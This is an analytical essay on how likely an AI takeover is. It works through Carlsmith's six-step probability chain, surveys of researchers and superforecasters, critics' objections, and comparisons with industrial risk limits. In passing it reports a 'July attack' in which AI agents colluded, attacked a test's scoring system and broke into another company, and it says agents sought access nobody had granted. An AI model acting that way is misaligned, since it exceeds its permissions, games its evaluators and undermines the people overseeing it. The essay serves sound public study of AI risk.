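Predictions from people who raise the alarm are harder to check, because they often give no date. Serazio presents the 2023 letter as an earlier panic much like the present one, but the letter warned of profound risks without saying when they would arrive. Kokotajlo was more specific. He and his colleagues wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superhuman AI probably arrives by 2027, so its central forecast can't be proved wrong before the end of next year.

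In these cases, doubters tended to underestimate what software would be able to do, while people who forecast rapid change overestimated how quickly that ability would transform work. The sample is small, and people with a point to make chose many of the examples. The pattern still fits the gap between invention and adoption that Narayanan and Kapoor describe, and it suggests more caution about predictions of robot armies than of better hacking.

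The absence of an AI takeover so far is weak evidence for either side. Someone who put the chance at 10% over a decade, spread evenly, would expect about a 1% chance each year. She would therefore predict a year without a takeover almost as confidently as a complete sceptic would.

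## How likely is a takeover, and what are the estimates worth?

Published estimates of the danger from AI run from a fraction of 1% to 99.99%. Some are for extinction, others for a permanent loss of human power or a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity, and many have no date. Most come with no explanation, but a few people have explained how they reached theirs, usually by listing what would have to go wrong and estimating the chance of each step.

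### From 65% to 5% in six steps

In 2021, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asked how likely it was that, by 2070, AI systems would cause an existential catastrophe by seeking power that nobody meant them to have. He meant an event that drastically reduces how good humanity's future could be. Extinction would qualify, and he thought humanity's permanent loss of power almost certainly would too.

His argument has six premises. *AI probability trees*, a post on LessWrong, lists them with his original figures. Each figure is the chance that a premise is true if all the earlier ones are, so multiplying them gives the chance that all six are true.

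| Premise | Chance, given the rows above | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Highly capable AI that plans becomes possible and affordable by 2070 | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
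| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

"Highly capable" here means better than the best people at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or hacking. The AI would also have to understand how power over people could help it carry out its plans.

Carlsmith called his figures subjective and unstable. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to above 10%, without giving new figures for the separate premises.

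Carlsmith gave a 40% chance each to aligned systems being much harder to build and to the damage growing into a permanent loss of power. Raising both inputs to 80% would make the final figure 20.6%, while lowering both to 10% would make it 0.3%. One reader might choose the higher pair because of the July attack on Hugging Face, and another the lower pair because an AI would still have to overcome human soldiers and keep its power stations running. Their estimates would differ by a factor of 64 even if they agreed on every other input. Carlsmith's own low and high inputs gave results from about 1% to about 40%.

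Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, assigned his own probabilities to the premises without looking at Carlsmith's numbers and got 3%. He wrote in the Alignment Newsletter that he had probably set the chance of serious damage too low and would now say about 4%. He considered the gap between his figure and Carlsmith's tiny compared with the overall uncertainty.

### Possible is not probable

Sceptics use the same structure to argue that a story can be very unlikely overall even if each step is possible. They can add that no AI system has done a trillion dollars of damage by seeking power, let alone disempowered humanity. "We are very far away," the computer scientist Oren Etzioni told Broad and Metz in *AI could possibly end humanity*. He would worry far more about a virus escaping from a laboratory than about an AI escaping from one.

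The early steps look closer to completion than they did in 2021, though. Companies already compete to sell agents that plan and act for days. If we assume that highly capable AI will be possible and that people will want to build it, Carlsmith's other four figures multiply to 9.9%. The later steps haven't happened yet, but that is only weak evidence that they won't.

Multiplying the chances of two failures can mislead when one failure makes the other more likely. Suppose the world is equally likely to turn out careful or careless about AI. In a careful world, people have a 10% chance of missing a rogue system and a 10% chance of failing to contain it. In a careless world, both chances are 90%. Each failure has a 50% chance overall, so multiplying them gives 25%. The correct chance of both is 41%, because the two failures tend to happen in the same world.

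Carlsmith avoids this mistake in principle by estimating each step on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened, but it is hard to imagine a world where AI has already done a trillion dollars of damage and judge what would happen next. The dependence between steps can also lower the risk, because damage on that scale might frighten governments into banning the systems responsible before anything worse happened.

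A long chain of steps can make almost any event look unlikely, because few people will give a step a 99% chance. Twelve steps at 90% each give only 28%. A forecaster could have split the July attack into six steps: agents with impossible tasks would find a way to exchange messages, others would answer, hundreds would cooperate, they would misjudge the scoring, they would break into another company, and OpenAI would take a week to realise. At 50% each, the forecast would have been 1.6%. That might have been reasonable for those exact events, but it would have been a poor guide to the chance that agents would break out of some test and attack somebody.

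The forecaster Eli Lifland makes a related complaint in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. He argues that Carlsmith frames the problem as avoiding a catastrophe, when people should ask how to reach a state in which one is extremely unlikely. He thinks this may bias readers towards low estimates. For example, if safety requires three achievements, each with an 80% chance given the ones before it, the chance of all three is only 51%. But listing what must go right can exaggerate the danger. Carlsmith tried rewriting his argument both as a list of things that must go wrong and as a list of things that must go right, and still got about 5%, though he admitted that he had grown used to his own numbers.

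Carlsmith's six premises also cover only some of the ways a catastrophe could happen. A reader commenting on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, the forum post that presented the argument, questioned why he treated a 5% chance that all six are true as roughly a 5% chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI in general. Carlsmith thought other scenarios might add a percentage point or two.

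The effect of several routes can be larger than that. Suppose an AI could take over by capturing existing weapons, by building its own, or by getting people to stand down, and that each route has a 3% chance of success. If the routes are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − 0.97³ ≈ 8.7%

These routes are probably not independent either, because an AI that was very good at deception would have a better chance on every one. The total would be 3% if the routes could succeed only together, and 9% if no two could succeed together. So counting three such routes can at most triple the estimate, and the more their causes overlap, the smaller the increase.

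### Which event, and by when?

Most people who give an estimate don't use a chain. Since 2016, the research group AI Impacts has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. Katja Grace, who also collected the objections to the case for AI risk, directs the surveys. The group conducted its latest survey in December 2024 but published the results only in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the group invited 19,874 researchers and analysed 1,580 responses. Staff of the leading AI companies were probably under-represented because they now publish less at those conferences. The figures for the previous survey come from *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026).

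The Forecasting Research Institute also consults superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events. The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) and IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* give figures from a tournament the institute held in 2022. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey from May and June 2026 that distinguished two scenarios for 2030: slow progress, in which AI is still only a capable assistant, and rapid progress, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical work.

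Personal estimates appear in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), in International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* and in Axios. The table groups all these figures by what people were estimating.

| Event | Who and when | By when | Estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction | Superforecasters, 2022 | 2100 | 0.38% | The Irish Times |
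| AI causes human extinction | AI experts, 2022 | 2100 | About 3% | IDM |
| AI causes human extinction | Evan Hubinger, September 2026 | Within 10 years | Above 10% | *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* |
| AI causes human extinction | Geoffrey Hinton, September 2026 | Within 10 years | 10% not unreasonable | International Business Times |
| Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | AI researchers, 2023 | No date | Median 5%, mean 16.2% | Kauk |
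| Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | AI researchers, December 2024 | No date | Median 10%, mean 18.3% | Portfolio |
| AI kills a tenth of humanity or more | Superforecasters, 2022 | 2100 | 2.1% | The Irish Times |
| AI kills a tenth of humanity or more | Experts, mid-2026 | 2100 | Median 2% (slow progress), 10% (rapid) | Forecasting Research Institute |
| AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage | Experts and superforecasters, mid-2026 | 2050 | Medians 62% and 70% | Forecasting Research Institute |
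| "Catastrophic outcome", undefined | Dario Amodei, reported September 2026 | No date | 10–25% | Axios |
| "Doom", undefined | Yann LeCun, reported September 2026 | No date | No figure; much less likely than a nuclear holocaust | Axios |

Hubinger's estimate and the expert panel's both mention 10%, but the figure has very different meanings, and Hubinger's estimate is far more alarming. A 10% risk is about 1% a year over ten years, but about 0.14% a year if spread evenly until 2100. The panel was also considering a much smaller disaster. Even with rapid progress, its median expert put the chance of AI killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2030 at 1%.

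None of these figures gives the chance of an AI takeover that people survive. The AI Impacts question comes closest, but its answers combine disempowerment with extinction. In September, Paul Christiano, another AI researcher, spoke specifically of a "meaningful risk" that loss of control could happen irreversibly "in the very near term". *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) gives no percentage for this risk.

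Estimates of how likely people are to use AI to take power are just as scarce. The nearest estimate in the Forecasting Research Institute survey is about democracies becoming authoritarian. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert sees a roughly 25% chance that this will happen to two of today's eight largest democratic economies by 2040. Governments can become authoritarian without AI, so this is not an estimate of the chance that people will use AI to seize power.

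### Who answers, and how

The median answer in the 2023 survey doesn't show how widely researchers disagreed. The middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%, and the mean was more than three times the median because a minority gave very high figures.

Results also depend on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed people attending a talk at Harvard, using a slightly altered version of the AI Impacts question. Before the talk, their median answer was about 50%. People worried about AI are more likely to attend such an event, so this result is weak evidence of opinion elsewhere.

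The same caution applies to AI company staff who speak publicly. In interviews published by the nonprofit Palisade Research, Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about 50%. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said at least 10%, which he called absurdly high. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* notes that Palisade found participants through its own contacts and acknowledges that they aren't representative.

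The AI Impacts surveys reach far more people, but Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects to how they frame the question about extinction. Grace replies in AI Impacts' 2025 *FAQ* that misunderstandings have led people to underestimate how robust the method is. Portfolio describes a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers that used an open-ended question instead, and only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. It is odd to put a 10% chance on extinction and still worry more about something else, so some respondents may not hold their figures very firmly.

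Opinion may have changed since December 2024, when 34% of researchers in the AI Impacts survey preferred slower AI development over the next five years and just as many preferred faster. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of respondents favoured slowing or stopping work on frontier AI. The two surveys asked different questions, so wording may explain part of the rise.

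Asking AI models doesn't provide a useful second opinion. Kauk put the AI Impacts question to 241 language models and got a median answer of 10%, with far less variation than among researchers' answers. Surveys, experts or forecasters were mentioned in 18% of the models' explanations. The answers were probably drawn from what people had written, including earlier survey results.

### "Just making a wild guess"

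Hinton has given figures of his own, but he told CNN that "anybody who estimates probabilities like that is really just making a wild guess", Axios reports. Big Technology's *It’s Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* goes further, calling the risk "completely unquantifiable" and arguing that a percentage makes guesswork look like mathematics.

Nobody can check a forecast of human extinction the way a weather forecaster can check her 10% forecasts of rain, by seeing whether it rained on about one in ten of those days. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions settled within months or a few years, and their skill may not carry over to questions about 2100.

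The philosopher Carissa Véliz told The Irish Times that predictions are guesses, not facts. In her book *Prophecy* she writes that they are "all over the place because we are clueless". She still thinks the superforecasters are probably closer to the truth than a group of nine forecasters who put the chance of AI killing most of humanity by 2200 at 30.5%.

A government that ignores the danger is acting as if the chance of a takeover were very low, even if it never gives a number, and one that bans advanced AI is acting as if the chance were high. Carlsmith gave numbers mainly because phrases such as "significant risk" make disagreements harder to see and discuss. His 5% estimate is weak evidence of how likely a catastrophe is, but a sceptic can use the six probabilities behind it to identify where they disagree.

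### Why debate hasn't settled it

In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 22 people for several weeks of debate to test whether discussion would bring the two sides together. Both groups estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, which the institute defined as extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. The concerned group, all specialists in AI or its risks, put it at 20%, while the sceptics, most of them superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. Neither group moved much towards the other.

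The participants also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best candidates was an independent finding that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The institute expected that learning whether AI could do this would close only about 1 percentage point of the 20-point gap. The July attack did not show all three abilities, because Hugging Face shut the agents out.

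People can agree about new evidence and still disagree about the conclusion. Suppose both groups learn something that is five times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if one isn't. The sceptics' estimate should rise from 0.12% to 0.6%, and the concerned group's from 20% to 56%. Both groups would have reasoned correctly, but the gap between their estimates would have grown from about 20 percentage points to about 55.

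The groups' starting points differ because they draw on different facts about the past. A sceptic may begin with how rarely anything has threatened the whole species and how slowly new technology usually changes society. Somebody more worried may begin with how completely humans dominate less intelligent animals. Neither comparison is obviously the right one for AI. The groups' estimates were much closer over the next thousand years, so much of their dispute was about how soon things could go badly wrong. The sceptics put the chance that AI would cause extinction, a large fall in population or widespread misery over that period at 30%, and the concerned group put it at 40%.

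The philosopher David Thorstad thinks high estimates are poorly supported. When he reviewed Carlsmith's argument, his own figures implied a chance far below one in 10,000. He argues that a claim as extraordinary as human disempowerment needs very strong evidence, and that its supporters often pass quickly over the most important step, from showing that power would be useful to an AI to showing that the AI would try to take it from everyone.

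Thorstad also doubts that AI could improve itself fast enough to leave people far behind, because good ideas tend to get harder to find and a research programme can go no faster than its slowest part. He warns that people tend to give their highest estimates to the dangers that are hardest to study. Researchers have examined the ways climate change might kill everyone and found most of them implausible, but they can't examine a superintelligence because none exists.

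The events of 2026 weaken some of this. Agents sought access that nobody had given them, and METR tentatively found no major bottleneck in Anthropic's research. But attacking a test's scoring system is very far from trying to disempower humanity, so Thorstad is still right to ask for evidence of the larger claim. His point about hard-to-study dangers is a good reason to distrust high estimates, but a weaker reason to trust very low ones, since those also depend on how a superintelligence would behave.

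### How much risk is too much?

A danger can deserve serious attention even if it is unlikely. Regulators already treat risks from factories and power stations this way. Britain's Health and Safety Executive suggests that an industrial hazard should not expose any member of the public to an annual chance of death above 1 in 10,000. It treats an annual chance below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between the two, whoever creates the hazard must keep reducing the risk until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

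We can compare AI with this standard using the superforecasters' 0.38% chance of extinction by 2100, the lowest extinction estimate in the table. With 8.3 billion people alive, the expected loss is:

0.0038 × 8.3 billion ≈ 32 million deaths

That is about 400,000 expected deaths a year over the 78 years from 2022 to 2100, or a yearly risk of about 1 in 20,000 for each person. This is half the British limit, but almost 50 times the level the regulator considers broadly acceptable. The AI experts' 3% works out to about four times the limit, and Hubinger's 10% in a decade to about 100 times.

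The comparison is rough, because the standard was designed for hazards that engineers can estimate from records of failed valves and past fires. But the superforecasters' figure would have to be about 50 times too high for the risk to be broadly acceptable. The comparison also leaves out an AI takeover in which nobody dies, which most people would still consider a disaster. By this standard, a government that took the superforecasters seriously should look for a remedy worth its cost, though the comparison doesn't show which remedy that is.

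Some high estimates of AI risk cover harms much smaller than a takeover. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts judged that 18 of 24 risks had a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if business continued as usual. IDM notes that many risk-management frameworks would call such odds "intolerable". But the study counted a loss of $100 billion as catastrophic, and Hurricane Katrina cost more than that. The estimates therefore support tighter controls on AI, but they don't imply anything close to a 10% chance of takeover.

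### Tiny chances of enormous harm

Multiplying probability by harm can also lead to absurd conclusions. Nick Bostrom imagined an unarmed mugger who promises Blaise Pascal a huge reward tomorrow if he hands over his wallet today. However little Pascal believes him, the mugger can keep raising the reward until the expected gain exceeds the value of the wallet.

Arguments about extinction can work the same way if they count everyone who might ever live. Suppose the future could contain 10 million billion people. Reducing the risk of extinction by one in a billion would then save 10 million lives on average, which seems to justify almost any sacrifice. But an opponent could claim that delaying AI has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing extinction, perhaps through a pandemic that AI would have prevented. Nobody has evidence precise enough to tell which probability is larger.

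This objection doesn't apply to the comparison with industrial safety, which counted only people alive today and used a probability of 0.38%. No airline would fly a plane with a 0.38% chance of crashing. The objection becomes serious if the chance of extinction this century is below about 0.01%, roughly the level the British standard treats as broadly acceptable, because the case for large sacrifices then depends increasingly on future generations. Thorstad's estimate for Carlsmith's scenario is below that level.

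The objection can also apply when the danger is large but a proposed remedy would hardly reduce it. A research project with a one-in-a-million chance of preventing a 1% risk of extinction would save, on average, 83 people alive today, which might be a bargain. But its proposers have even less basis for the one-in-a-million figure than for the 1%.

Thorstad has shown that the appeal to future generations has another weakness. Suppose humanity faces the same chance of extinction, r, in every century. Counting the present one, the average number of centuries it survives is:

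(1 − r) / r

If the risk of extinction is 10% in every century, humanity survives for another 9 centuries on average. Removing all the risk from the present century raises that average to 10. If the risk is 1% per century, removing this century's risk raises the average from 99 to 100. The gain is one century in both cases. Preventing extinction now secures a vast future only if later centuries are much safer, perhaps because aligned AI would protect people from other dangers. People who appeal to that future have to defend this assumption, but the case for protecting the 8.3 billion people alive today doesn't depend on it.
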